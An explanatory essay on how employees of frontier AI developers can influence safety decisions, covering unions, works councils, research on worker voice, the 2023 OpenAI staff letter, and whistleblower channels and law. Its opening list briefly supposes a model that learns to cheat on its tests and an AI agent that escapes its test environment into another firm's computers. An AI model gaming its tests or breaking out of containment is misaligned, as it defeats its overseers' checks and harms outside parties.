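# Staff Participation in Safety Decisions at AI Developers

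## The decisions at stake and the ways staff can take part

Staff participation is any arrangement by which employees, alone or through representatives, influence a company's decisions. In most industries it deals mainly with pay, hours and working conditions. At frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, some employees also want it to cover which models the company trains, how it tests them, and who may use them. They argue partly that they know things other people do not. The law professor Kate Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, argues that the people who write the code and train the models can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can.

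### Six safety decisions

Much of the argument concerns a handful of decisions that every frontier developer has to make, most of them repeatedly.

- The company changes its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, internal use or release. For example, it raises the score at which a model counts as dangerous, and a model that needed extra protection last year no longer does.
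- It starts or pauses a training run. Halfway through, engineers notice that the model has learned to cheat on its tests, and someone has to say whether the run stops while they find out why.
- It releases a model. The launch date is public, the marketing is ready, and one safety test is still unfinished.
- It gives outside testers access. An independent institute asks for three weeks with the unreleased model, and the company offers four days.
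- It accepts a customer or a use. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.
- It responds to an incident. Incident response covers the steps after a safety failure: containing it, investigating, informing others, and deciding when to resume work. Say an AI agent gets out of its test environment and into another firm's computers. Whom does the company tell first, and when does it start testing again?

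Only the Google example is real, and it shows that companies can answer the same question differently. Nolan writes that OpenAI and xAI agreed to similar contracts, while Anthropic refused, and that the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

Executives normally make these decisions. The process varies by company, but usually an internal safety committee, with members from research, security, legal and policy teams, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a small leadership group decides. The board or one of its committees oversees the process and may have to approve changes to the framework. A customer contract may instead go through the sales and legal departments, so the safety committee may hear of it late.

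Employees already run the tests, write the reports and sit on the committee, but they do so as specialists whom management chose and can move to other work. A representative, by contrast, answers to the colleagues who elected her. A committee can consist entirely of employees and still have nobody on it who speaks for the staff, so anyone assessing such an arrangement should check early whether management chose the members or colleagues elected them.

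### Six forms of participation, applied to one release

The forms of participation differ in how much of the decision they take out of management's control. A single hypothetical case can illustrate them all, from weakest to strongest. Suppose a developer's framework allows a release only if the model refuses at least 98 percent of test requests for help with a biological weapon. The new model refuses 97 percent. Launch is ten days away, and the leadership is inclined to proceed and compensate by monitoring users more closely.

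In individual reporting, one employee raises a concern with a manager, a hotline or a designated officer. The engineer who ran the test can write that the result of 97 is below the required 98, so a release would break the company's own rule. Her report might be enough to stop the launch if the leadership did not know the result, but in this case it does. It can thank her and go ahead, and her colleagues may never learn that she objected.

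With a right to information, staff or their representatives learn the score, the threshold and the plan. They have no right to an answer, but they can check the company's public statements against what they have learned, and forty people can consider a problem that only one person knew about before. A memo with this information is much more useful ten days before the launch than on the morning of it.

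Consultation requires management to inform staff representatives and also hear their views before deciding, but management still makes the decision. The representatives could bring the engineer to the meeting, ask for a second run of the test because one percentage point may be noise, or suggest releasing first to a few hundred vetted customers. If the leadership genuinely listened while the question was still open, it would have met its duty, even if it then launched on schedule.

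Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that aims at a binding or jointly accepted agreement. Ten days is a short time to bargain over a single model, so most of the effect would come from a rule the two sides had agreed on earlier, for instance that a failed test postpones a release until a second team has repeated the test. The union's representatives could then hold the company to that rule. Without one, the union can ask for talks and, where the law allows, threaten a strike, but the employer can still refuse.

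The strength of a union's bargaining is separate from the range of subjects it may bargain over. In November 2026, UK staff at Rockstar Games voted against having a recognised union. Recognition would have brought bargaining over pay, overtime, bonuses, leave and pensions, but only consultation over future changes such as the introduction of AI and layoffs, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). An AI developer could easily end up with a similar split, with strong staff rights over holidays and weak ones over releases.

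Under joint decision, neither side can go ahead alone. The release would need the consent of the staff's representatives, and if they withheld it, the model would wait until the two sides agreed or a neutral third party ruled. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a place in the ethics review, in decisions on deployment, or on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Such a place would be worth having and would give staff better access to documents, but a single staff member whom nine others can outvote has something closer to consultation than joint decision.

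The highest form of participation is the right to refuse work or to stop it. Under a right to refuse, the company may not punish an engineer who declines to prepare the model for release, but it may give the job to someone else. A right to stop work goes further, because whoever holds it can halt the release itself until someone has dealt with the failed test. Nolan reports that the DeepMind staff who want a union have asked for an individual right to refuse on moral grounds. Staff can use either right to hold back this model, but to write a better test or correct a badly chosen threshold they need consultation, bargaining or a share in the decision.

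This order is rough. Consulting staff early on every release might do more for safety than a bargaining right that covers only pay, and staff can't use a right to refuse if they never hear that a test failed.

### Unions, bargaining units and works councils

An engineer can report a concern on her own, but consultation and bargaining require a body that can represent the staff. The legal rights of such a body depend on its type.

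A union is an organisation of workers that deals with employers on its members' behalf. It is independent if neither the employer nor the state controls or funds it. A staff forum that the personnel department set up, funds and can dissolve is not an independent union, even if people speak frankly at its meetings.

A recognised union is one that the employer accepts as a bargaining partner, by choice or because the law requires it. A union can have members in a company for years without being recognised. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Andrias dates to 2021, is open to Google employees in the United States, but Google does not bargain with it as their representative. A union can also gain formal access to staff before it is recognised. In November 2026 the British union Prospect announced an agreement that lets it speak to Google's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures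 access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect can use this access to recruit members, but it does not yet negotiate for anyone there.

In Britain, if an employer won't agree to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides whether the employer must do so. In Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite and the Communication Workers Union ask staff to sign because the unions have to show the CAC that a majority of workers favour their application.

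The majority is counted within a bargaining unit, the defined group of employees for whom a union negotiates. A unit of London researchers would leave out colleagues in California who may be testing the same model, as well as everyone on another firm's payroll. Andrias considers this second exclusion a serious weakness in the American system, because US law only requires employers to bargain with their own employees, while AI depends on long chains of contractors, cloud workers, data annotators and content moderators at many firms.

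A works council is a body elected by all the employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. It has statutory rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent, so it does not have to win recognition first. Works councils are common in Germany and the Netherlands, but the United States has no statutory equivalent.

### Working conditions and harm to the public

The engineer with the failed test might complain that the model could help someone build a weapon, or that her manager pressed her to sign a test report she believes is false. The first complaint concerns harm to the public, and the second concerns her own working conditions. Both arise from the same work, but much of the law on staff participation depends on this difference.

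Labour law developed around the workplace. In the United States, employers may not punish employees for protected concerted activity, which is joint action about their work, with or without a union. Employers must also negotiate with a certified or recognised union over mandatory subjects of bargaining, mainly pay, hours and conditions of work. Danger to people outside the company does not obviously fit either category. Whistleblower laws do deal with public harm, but they tend to protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, often a breach of the law. They may therefore not protect staff who report that a company released a model against its own voluntary rule, since the company may not have broken any law.

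Organisers seeking union recognition for Google DeepMind's London staff wrote to colleagues in November 2026 that "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed", according to a WIRED report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). But their formal request concerned pay, hours and holidays, and business strategy and corporate governance apparently lie outside it, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Union supporters told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that management now argues staff may negotiate over things like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

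The line between working conditions and product decisions is not always clear. If a test team works three nights in a row to meet a launch date, the long hours are grounds for complaint and a reason to distrust the test. A right to refuse a project is also close to the line, because it concerns what an employer can make an employee do, even when she refuses because of what the product might do to others. So a demand that the company not discipline anyone for declining to sign off on a test probably has a better chance of counting as a working condition than a demand that it never release a model that fails one, although both would apply to the same launch.

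### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have a recognised union for its research staff. In May, Nolan described the London bid at Google DeepMind as an attempt to form the first union at any frontier AI lab, and on 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the staff there had yet to vote. Unions are scarce in American computing jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that about 239,000 of the 6.5 million employees in computer and mathematical occupations, or 3.7 percent, belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 10.0 percent of all employees and 5.9 percent of those in the private sector. Unions represented 4.4 percent of the computing group, including non-members whose jobs a union contract covers. The figures average eleven months of data because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. They cover all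 employees in these occupations, including those in government, and do not separate out AI researchers.

Pay may be part of the explanation. Across the whole economy, full-time union members had higher median weekly earnings than non-union workers in 2025, $1,404 against $1,174. In computing, members had lower median earnings, $1,665 against $2,045. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that such comparisons leave out many things that affect earnings, so they don't show that joining a union lowers a programmer's salary. Still, organisers have less evidence to support a promise of better pay for programmers than for construction workers.

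Andrias also gives the usual cultural reasons: tech workers are well paid, see themselves as professionals on management's side, and believe in the company's mission. She thinks this belief can also set them against management, because many chose their careers thinking technology would benefit society and feel betrayed when their employer builds targeting systems for drones. That may well describe DeepMind, where the complaint is about military customers. But the groups that voted for a union in her account, Google contract workers in Pittsburgh and technology staff at The New York Times, don't train frontier models.

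## Whether a staff say makes decisions safer

Employees may deserve some influence over their work whatever it does for safety. The claim that their influence also makes AI safer is a separate one, and it usually rests on four premises:

1. The people who build and test a model see its dangers before executives, regulators or the public do.
2. They are under less commercial pressure than executives, so they are more willing to act on what they see.
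3. Representation gets them to speak, because management can't ignore or punish an elected body as easily as it can one engineer.
4. Management, once it has heard them, decides better than it would have alone.

The argument that a staff say makes decisions safer requires staff to see the danger, oppose the launch, speak up, and win the vote. If any of these doesn't happen, the company releases the same model on the same day as it would have without a staff say.

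### What staff know

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that the people closest to the technology know which fixes might help and which would backfire, and that they can act much faster than governments can legislate. This seems right for facts that come up in the work. For example, someone on the test team knows that the last run used an old version of the model, or that the grading script counts half an answer as a refusal, but executives learn this only if somebody tells them.

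But this knowledge is narrow. The engineer whose model failed the weapons test doesn't know what the company has promised a customer, and she may not know whether rival models already give the same help. Some dangers appear only after release, when users often find them first. Most of her colleagues know no more about biological weapons than the directors do, and in a company of three thousand people, perhaps ten understand that test. An elected body of salespeople and web developers adds little unless it can call in those ten and hear them without their manager present. An assessor should probably check whether the body has this power before counting its seats.

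### Pay, shares and who applies for the job

The claim that staff feel less commercial pressure is weaker. A Brookings commentary supports it by observing that staff hear more criticism than their leaders, have less ego at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. But it also describes the difference between worker and owner at an AI lab as one of degree, and puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more.

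In the months before a share sale, staff may be as reluctant as executives to hear bad news. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in company shares, which the company plans to let her sell in four months. If she speaks up about a failed safety test, the launch might be delayed, which might cut the company's valuation by a tenth and cost her $300,000. The chief executive would lose far more but could probably afford it more easily.

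Shareholders also lose money if a product causes a disaster, so shares give staff some reason to be careful. This incentive works for harms that lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but works badly for harms that arrive years later or that nobody can trace to one model. A company could ask representatives to stay out of release decisions just before they sell shares, or pay them more in cash, but neither would help much if the colleagues who elect them hold the same shares.

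People also choose where they work, and someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models will rarely apply to a company that builds them. Many who do apply want faster progress because they expect it to cure diseases or because they find the work exciting. Those who lose confidence in the company tend to leave, so the remaining staff are a little more enthusiastic on average. Brookings is more hopeful and expects others, often with similar ideas, to replace those who resign.

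Self-selection can also produce a more cautious staff. Some people join a developer because it has promised to be careful, and some of Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build AI with different values on safety. The balance surely differs between companies. An assessor would learn more from an anonymous staff survey about specific decisions, such as whether to launch after a narrowly failed test, than from general impressions of engineers.

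Giving staff a say could make decisions safer even if they are no more careful than executives, since hardly anyone proposes that staff replace management. The effect depends on how the two groups decide together. If staff can only delay a release, for instance until a second team has repeated a failed test, enthusiastic staff might seldom use this power, but they couldn't use it to speed up the launch. If staff have votes that can speed up a release as well as delay it, or can threaten to leave unless the company moves faster, enthusiastic staff can make the company less safe.

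A delay at one developer may also help a less careful rival. This is a serious objection to a year-long pause, but hardly to the two days it takes to repeat a test. Staff at several companies could in principle act together to avoid giving a rival this advantage.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most successful use of staff power at a frontier developer was probably at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff used it against the board whose job was to put the public first. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company. Its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It had no duty to maximise profits for investors and could in principle let the company lose most of its value if the mission required that.

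OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, citing a lack of candour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, along with three senior researchers and dozens of other staff, and the board named a new interim chief executive on Sunday. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

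The staff letter appeared on Monday. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that about 500 people signed at first, including several executives, and that the number passed 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories told the directors that their conduct showed they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They wrote that they might leave and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* gives the wording as "may" resign, which is weaker than the threat in most headlines.

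Altman was back within the week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. On 24 November, Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that experts still warned of a brain drain.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff will restrain a developer. Several motives could explain the letter. Many signatories were loyal to Altman. Many held shares, and press reports at the time described a planned sale of some employee shares, which the crisis put in doubt. Signatories may also have feared that the company would collapse, or been angry that the board had removed its leader with so little explanation. A person could have signed for all of these reasons, and nobody can now work out how much each one mattered.

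The letter doesn't show that the staff rejected a safety measure, because the board never presented one. The board publicly said it fired Altman for a lack of candour, and didn't mention a particular model, test or release. So the 747 signatories did not directly choose speed over safety. But this is little reassurance to supporters of staff power, because the staff tried to remove the board while they still knew very little about its reasons, and an oversight board will sometimes have reasons it can't make public.

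The 97 percent figure may also overstate support for Altman. The list grew by about 250 names in a day, after senior executives had already signed, and anyone who declined would have been one of 23 people. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. A secret ballot would probably still have produced a majority for Altman, though perhaps a smaller one.

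The episode is easy to overrate as evidence of staff power, because the staff had powerful allies. Brookings uses it to show that AI researchers have a strong position because a lab can't quickly replace them. One technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that has since grown. But South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had jobs ready for him and his colleagues. Staff who wanted to stop a profitable launch would have the investors against them, and it is hard to imagine another company offering to hire 700 people for refusing to release a product.

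Brookings suggests that the OpenAI board's discussion about dismissing Sam Altman might have gone differently if staff had elected a representative to the board. The representative could have told the other directors how staff would react, or told staff that the directors had reasons worth hearing. She could also have warned Altman. Anyone designing such an arrangement after 2023 should at least separate the right to inform and question an oversight board from the power to dismiss it, since staff can have broad rights to do the first without being able to do the second.

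### Miners and factory workers

The best evidence for the premise that representation gets people to speak comes from coal mines. Miners can choose not to report an injury such as a bad back, while deaths are hard for a company to hide. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground bituminous mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. It controlled for hours worked, mine size, age, productivity, recent injuries and safety penalties, among other factors.

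Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths (95 percent confidence intervals). Traumatic injuries include fractures, amputations, burns and other visible damage from a single accident. The range for deaths is wide partly because there were only 353 deaths, 75 of them in union mines. But union mines reported over 25 percent more injuries of other kinds, such as strains that build up over months, which a doctor can't easily verify.

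Morantz attributes this pattern largely to reporting. Miners without a union may hide injuries because they fear reprisal, while some unions may encourage exaggerated claims. If the fear of reprisal matters most, the pattern fits the argument that a staff say improves safety, because people report more small problems and fewer of them die. An AI developer that introduces staff representation should likewise expect reported incidents to rise at first, and its board would be wrong to take the increase as a sign of failure.

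The comparison can't prove that unions caused the lower death rate. Most researchers think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case the true benefit is larger than it looks. But the most careless owners might be the best at keeping unions out, in which case the true benefit is smaller. Morantz could not settle this by following the same mine before and after its union status changed, since only about 6 percent of mines changed status, often during an economic upheaval. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found either no benefit or more injuries in union mines, and most research in other industries has found no significant reduction in accidents from unionisation.

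Besides giving miners a voice, the union had local safety committees that carried out their own inspections, accompanied federal inspectors and trained workers. In extreme cases, the union's contract let them shut down a hazardous section of a mine. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a voice from the effects of a contract, a right to stop work and government inspections. A staff forum at an AI company may lack all three.

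Government documents have overstated a weak result from British research on joint safety committees. Reilly and colleagues published the best-known study in 1995, using a 1990 survey of 432 private manufacturing plants. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone. The estimate was 5.7 lower where unions chose all the employee members of a joint committee, 3.4 lower where unions chose some of them, and 4.9 lower where they chose none. Government documents said that union safety committees halve injuries, although committees without any union-chosen members had done nearly as well.

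Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not repeat the analysis with the same survey. Their estimate for management alone was 5.1 injuries per 1,000, and most joint arrangements were between 4.1 and 4.8. The original study had used 42 variables on 432 plants, so some categories contained only a few cases. Only one arrangement stayed significantly better in the new analysis, and its estimate was based on 12 plants. They concluded that the data supported only the general point that management should not handle safety alone.

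A later survey, from 1998, gave more favourable results. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) used its data and found that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. But this too was a comparison at a single point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

All these studies concern people protecting themselves. A miner who reports a loose roof may be saving her own life, and her colleagues will back her because they work under the same roof. An AI engineer who reports that a model failed a weapons test is mostly protecting strangers, and her colleagues may lose money if the company acts on her report. The mining results are good evidence about fear and reporting, but much weaker evidence that a staff body would defend the public's interests.

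### Patients and members of the public

Research on nurses and police officers is closer to the AI case because it measures harm to other people. The nursing and police studies have opposite results.

Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016), in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, used patient discharge records to study hospital unionisation in California between 1996 and 2005. Hospitals where nurses voted for a union did better on 12 of 13 patient outcomes that nursing might affect than hospitals where the vote failed. This comparison is better than most because nurses in both groups had wanted a union enough to hold a vote. Quality had often been falling before a union campaign, and once the researchers allowed for that decline, union hospitals also did better on the same 12 outcomes than hospitals that held no vote.

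The largest improvements came in the year of unionisation. That timing fits the union having caused them, but they came surprisingly soon to be effects of the contract, because a first contract can take a long time to negotiate. Perhaps managers paid more attention to nurses as soon as the union won the vote.

Another Californian study, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, looked at deaths from heart attacks. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, mortality was 5.5 percent lower where nurses had a union, a difference of 0.8 percentage points against an average death rate of 14.6 percent. The adjustment covers only differences the researchers could measure, so other features of the hospitals may explain some of the gap.

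The police study has an unusually clear design. In January 2003 Florida's Supreme Court gave county sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively, which officers in city police departments already had. Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2019), in *Collective Bargaining and Police Misconduct*, compared how violent misconduct changed in the two groups between 1996 and 2015. The trends were parallel before the ruling, but afterwards incidents of violent misconduct in sheriffs' offices rose about 40 percent relative to police departments.

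The 40 percent increase is small in absolute terms. The average office had about 0.5 such incidents a year before the ruling, and the estimated increase was 0.2, or one extra incident every five years in an office of 210 officers. The effect was strongest where deputies went on to sign a collective agreement, and smaller and only borderline significant where they did not. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2022), the later journal version of the research, uses the same design.

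In 2019, Goncalves used similar Florida data to compare agencies whose officers had voted for a union with agencies whose officers had voted against one. He found only small and statistically insignificant effects on misconduct. Dharmapala and colleagues think their results and his are fairly consistent where they overlap, because they studied the right to bargain and he studied the outcome of union votes. The right can change behaviour even in an agency without a union contract, since managers know that the officers could organise. Still, the difference between the results is a reason not to treat the 40 percent figure as settled.

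Unions often negotiate procedural rights for police officers under investigation, which can make it harder to discipline them. This suggests why nurses and police might differ. Understaffing a ward harms both nurses and patients, so a union that wins more staff helps both. Disciplining a violent officer protects the public but hurts the officer, so a union that defends its member may leave the public worse off. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits their results.

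Some safety decisions at AI developers benefit both staff and the public, such as giving a test team enough time. Tighter controls on who can copy a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, protect the public against theft of the weights, but they also mean that the company logs what engineers do and searches their laptops. A staff body might well resist such controls. It might also defend an engineer who had switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline.

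The same employment protection could cover both that engineer and a colleague who reported her. An agreement could protect people who report a mistake promptly while still letting the company act against deliberate violations. Aviation's joint incident reviews are meant to make the same distinction.

The hospital numbers themselves don't apply to AI developers. Hospitals record thousands of deaths, so researchers can detect a difference of less than one percentage point. The worst harms people fear from AI are rare or have never happened, so comparing a few developers could not show whether staff participation had made those harms less likely.

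### Employees on company boards

The hardest premise to test is that management makes better decisions after hearing from staff. The most careful research on a formal staff role in company decisions concerns employee seats on boards. In 1994, Germany stopped requiring employees to elect a third of the supervisory board at stock corporations that were founded after 10 August of that year and were below a size limit. Slightly older companies had to keep their employee directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) uses this cutoff to compare companies that differed in little except their founding date.

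The researchers found no detectable effect on wages and could rule out an increase of more than about 4 percent in the pay premium that a company offers. Companies with employee directors had, if anything, more capital, and their value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher. This contradicts economists' long-standing prediction that employee directors would discourage investment because workers would use their seats to take a larger share of the profits.

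Results from elsewhere are similar. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that a 1991 Finnish law on employee representation, which covered companies with at least 150 employees, had small positive effects on wages and larger ones on productivity. Companies could negotiate the form of representation with their workers, and often chose arrangements for sharing information that did not change who held formal power. A newer study of large French companies, which had to admit employee directors from 2015, found much the same, although labour relations are far more hostile in France than in Germany or Finland. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), a wider review, also found effects that were zero or slightly positive.

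These results help answer the objection that a staff role would cripple a company in a competitive industry. They provide almost no evidence about safety, because the researchers measured outcomes such as pay, investment and productivity, not accidents or harm to customers. A director who has no effect on average wages might still stop one reckless launch in ten years, and this research wouldn't show it.

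Jäger and Schoefer offer three reasons why the effects are so small, and each applies differently to AI. First, shareholders can nearly always outvote employee directors, as they could at an AI developer. Second, many European workplaces already involve staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. Some AI labs may be similar, with researchers who argue openly with the leadership, but a seat would add more at a lab that has become secretive. Third, Europe's strong labour laws and industry-wide agreements may already solve the problems a board seat could address. American AI companies have far fewer of these protections, so a seat there might matter more, or it might leave its holder isolated.

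Jäger and colleagues note that votes on German supervisory boards are often unanimous. This could mean employee directors win their points before the meeting, or they go along with the majority because they would lose anyway. To tell which, an assessor would need to see whether proposals change between the first draft and the vote.

### The lack of a public mandate

Even a well-informed, careful and outspoken staff would have no mandate from the public. They are a few thousand unelected, highly paid people in San Francisco and London, and the models they build affect people who will never meet them. If their representatives could block a release, they might deny a useful medical tool to millions of patients. A veto over customers might lead them to refuse work that an elected government had lawfully ordered, as some Google employees wanted when they asked the company to reject all classified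 military contracts.

Executives and investors have no mandate either, so staff are no worse placed than the people who decide now, but including another unelected group doesn't give the decisions a mandate. Andrias goes further and argues that organised workers have served wider interests before, citing the American autoworkers, whose union's leadership supported the civil rights movement. The police study shows that unions can also work against wider interests.

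How much the objection matters depends on the power staff would have. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon needs no mandate, because she is deciding only about her own labour. Representatives who tell a regulator that the company has misreported a test do not need one either, because they are only informing a public body, which still makes the decision. A permanent veto over models or customers is much harder to justify without some role for people outside the company. A power to delay a release until an independent reviewer has examined it would fall somewhere in between, and the public would have more reason to accept it if staff did not choose the reviewer alone.

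## Reporting channels and safety committees set up by the company

An engineer who wants to object to a release usually starts with the reporting channel her employer provides. The company writes the channel's rules, chooses who reads the reports and can change both, so management keeps nearly all control over the decision. But an internal channel is the easiest form of staff participation to set up, and California now requires the largest developers to have one.

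### The Right to Warn letter

Many of the demands that people now make of these channels go back to June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help to them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which have had mixed success:

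1. The company won't forbid criticism of how it handles risks, or take away vested pay to punish it. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clauses for most former staff in May 2024, shortly before the letter, and Anthropic promised that October that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns.
2. Staff can report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports, but the company's own people read them first. No frontier developer appears to send them to an independent expert body.
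3. The company supports open criticism and lets staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets. OpenAI's policy promises to protect disagreement inside the company and says much less about disagreement outside it.
4. The company won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No frontier developer appears to have promised this to all its staff, though EU law gives some of them a similar right.

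OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous reporting line to April 2024, two months before the letter appeared, so the letter was not responsible for all of these measures.

### What the companies promise

The most detailed public text is the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) revised in January. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Outside the EU it doesn't mention former employees. Anyone it covers can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify them.

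OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. Misconduct covers breaches of the law or company policy and dangers to health and safety at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask how colleagues are treating them.

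An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can also go to the compliance department. Compliance and relevant experts then consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's policy, this process is not a formal investigation and has no set deadline.

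Under this policy, an employee who reports a padded expense claim can expect an update within a month, but one who reports a dangerous model can't. There are sensible reasons to treat the two kinds of report differently, since an investigator can find out whether someone took a bribe, while competent people may disagree for months about whether a model is safe enough.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that Anthropic's published rules for the anonymous channel cover only breaches of that framework and leave other misconduct to policies the company hadn't made public. The channel runs on an outside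 company's platform and seems to be open to research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, as well as staff. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of applying the framework. The March 2025 version of the framework required this officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases, and provided for complaints about the officer to go to directors.

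Less is public about the other companies' channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described OpenAI in December 2025 as the only major company that had published its policy. Anthropic published its own soon after. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it lets job applicants and outsiders check its terms. Google's general code of conduct directs staff to a manager, the personnel department or an ethics helpline. US securities law also requires listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but this is little help to someone with a complaint about a model.

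The table compares the company policies with the legal minimums in California and the EU.

| Policy or law | Who may report | Anonymous? | Who receives it | Does the board hear? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Staff, contractors and other service providers | Yes | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal and others | Audit Committee, in some serious cases | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days |
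| OpenAI, safety concerns | The same people | Yes | Compliance | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance refers it | Notice when the review ends, no deadline |
| Anthropic's scaling-policy channel | Staff, directors and apparently some outside partners | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer | Regular updates on substantial cases (2025 framework) | At least California's minimum for staff the law covers |
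| xAI | xAI employees | Not public | Not public | Not public | As for Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | No public AI safety reporting policy in December 2025 | Not public | Not public | Not public | As for Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle risks of critical safety incidents | Yes | Company decides | Officers and directors, every quarter | Monthly update |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors and others | Each country decides | An impartial person or department | No general rule | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |

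AIWI warns that promises in company policies rarely create rights an employee can enforce in court, because American technology companies usually reserve the freedom to dismiss people at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, if nearly everyone who reports a concern starts with a manager, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if these are no riskier than going to a regulator.

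### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its rules on internal reporting channels apply to developers that have trained a very large model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must let covered employees report anonymously and must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

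SB 53 covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs a weapons test clearly qualifies, but a web developer who sees the result may not. The law also covers few dangers, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in early 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Child-safety concerns like hers would probably fall outside the law.

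SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a test promised in its framework may be breaking the law. An employee who reports the skipped test could then point to a legal violation, which the Right to Warn signatories could not do.

In its policy, OpenAI mentions SB 53 and tells staff they can report to California's attorney general. But the policy doesn't include a promise of monthly updates on safety concerns, so an assessor should ask whether OpenAI provides them under a separate procedure.

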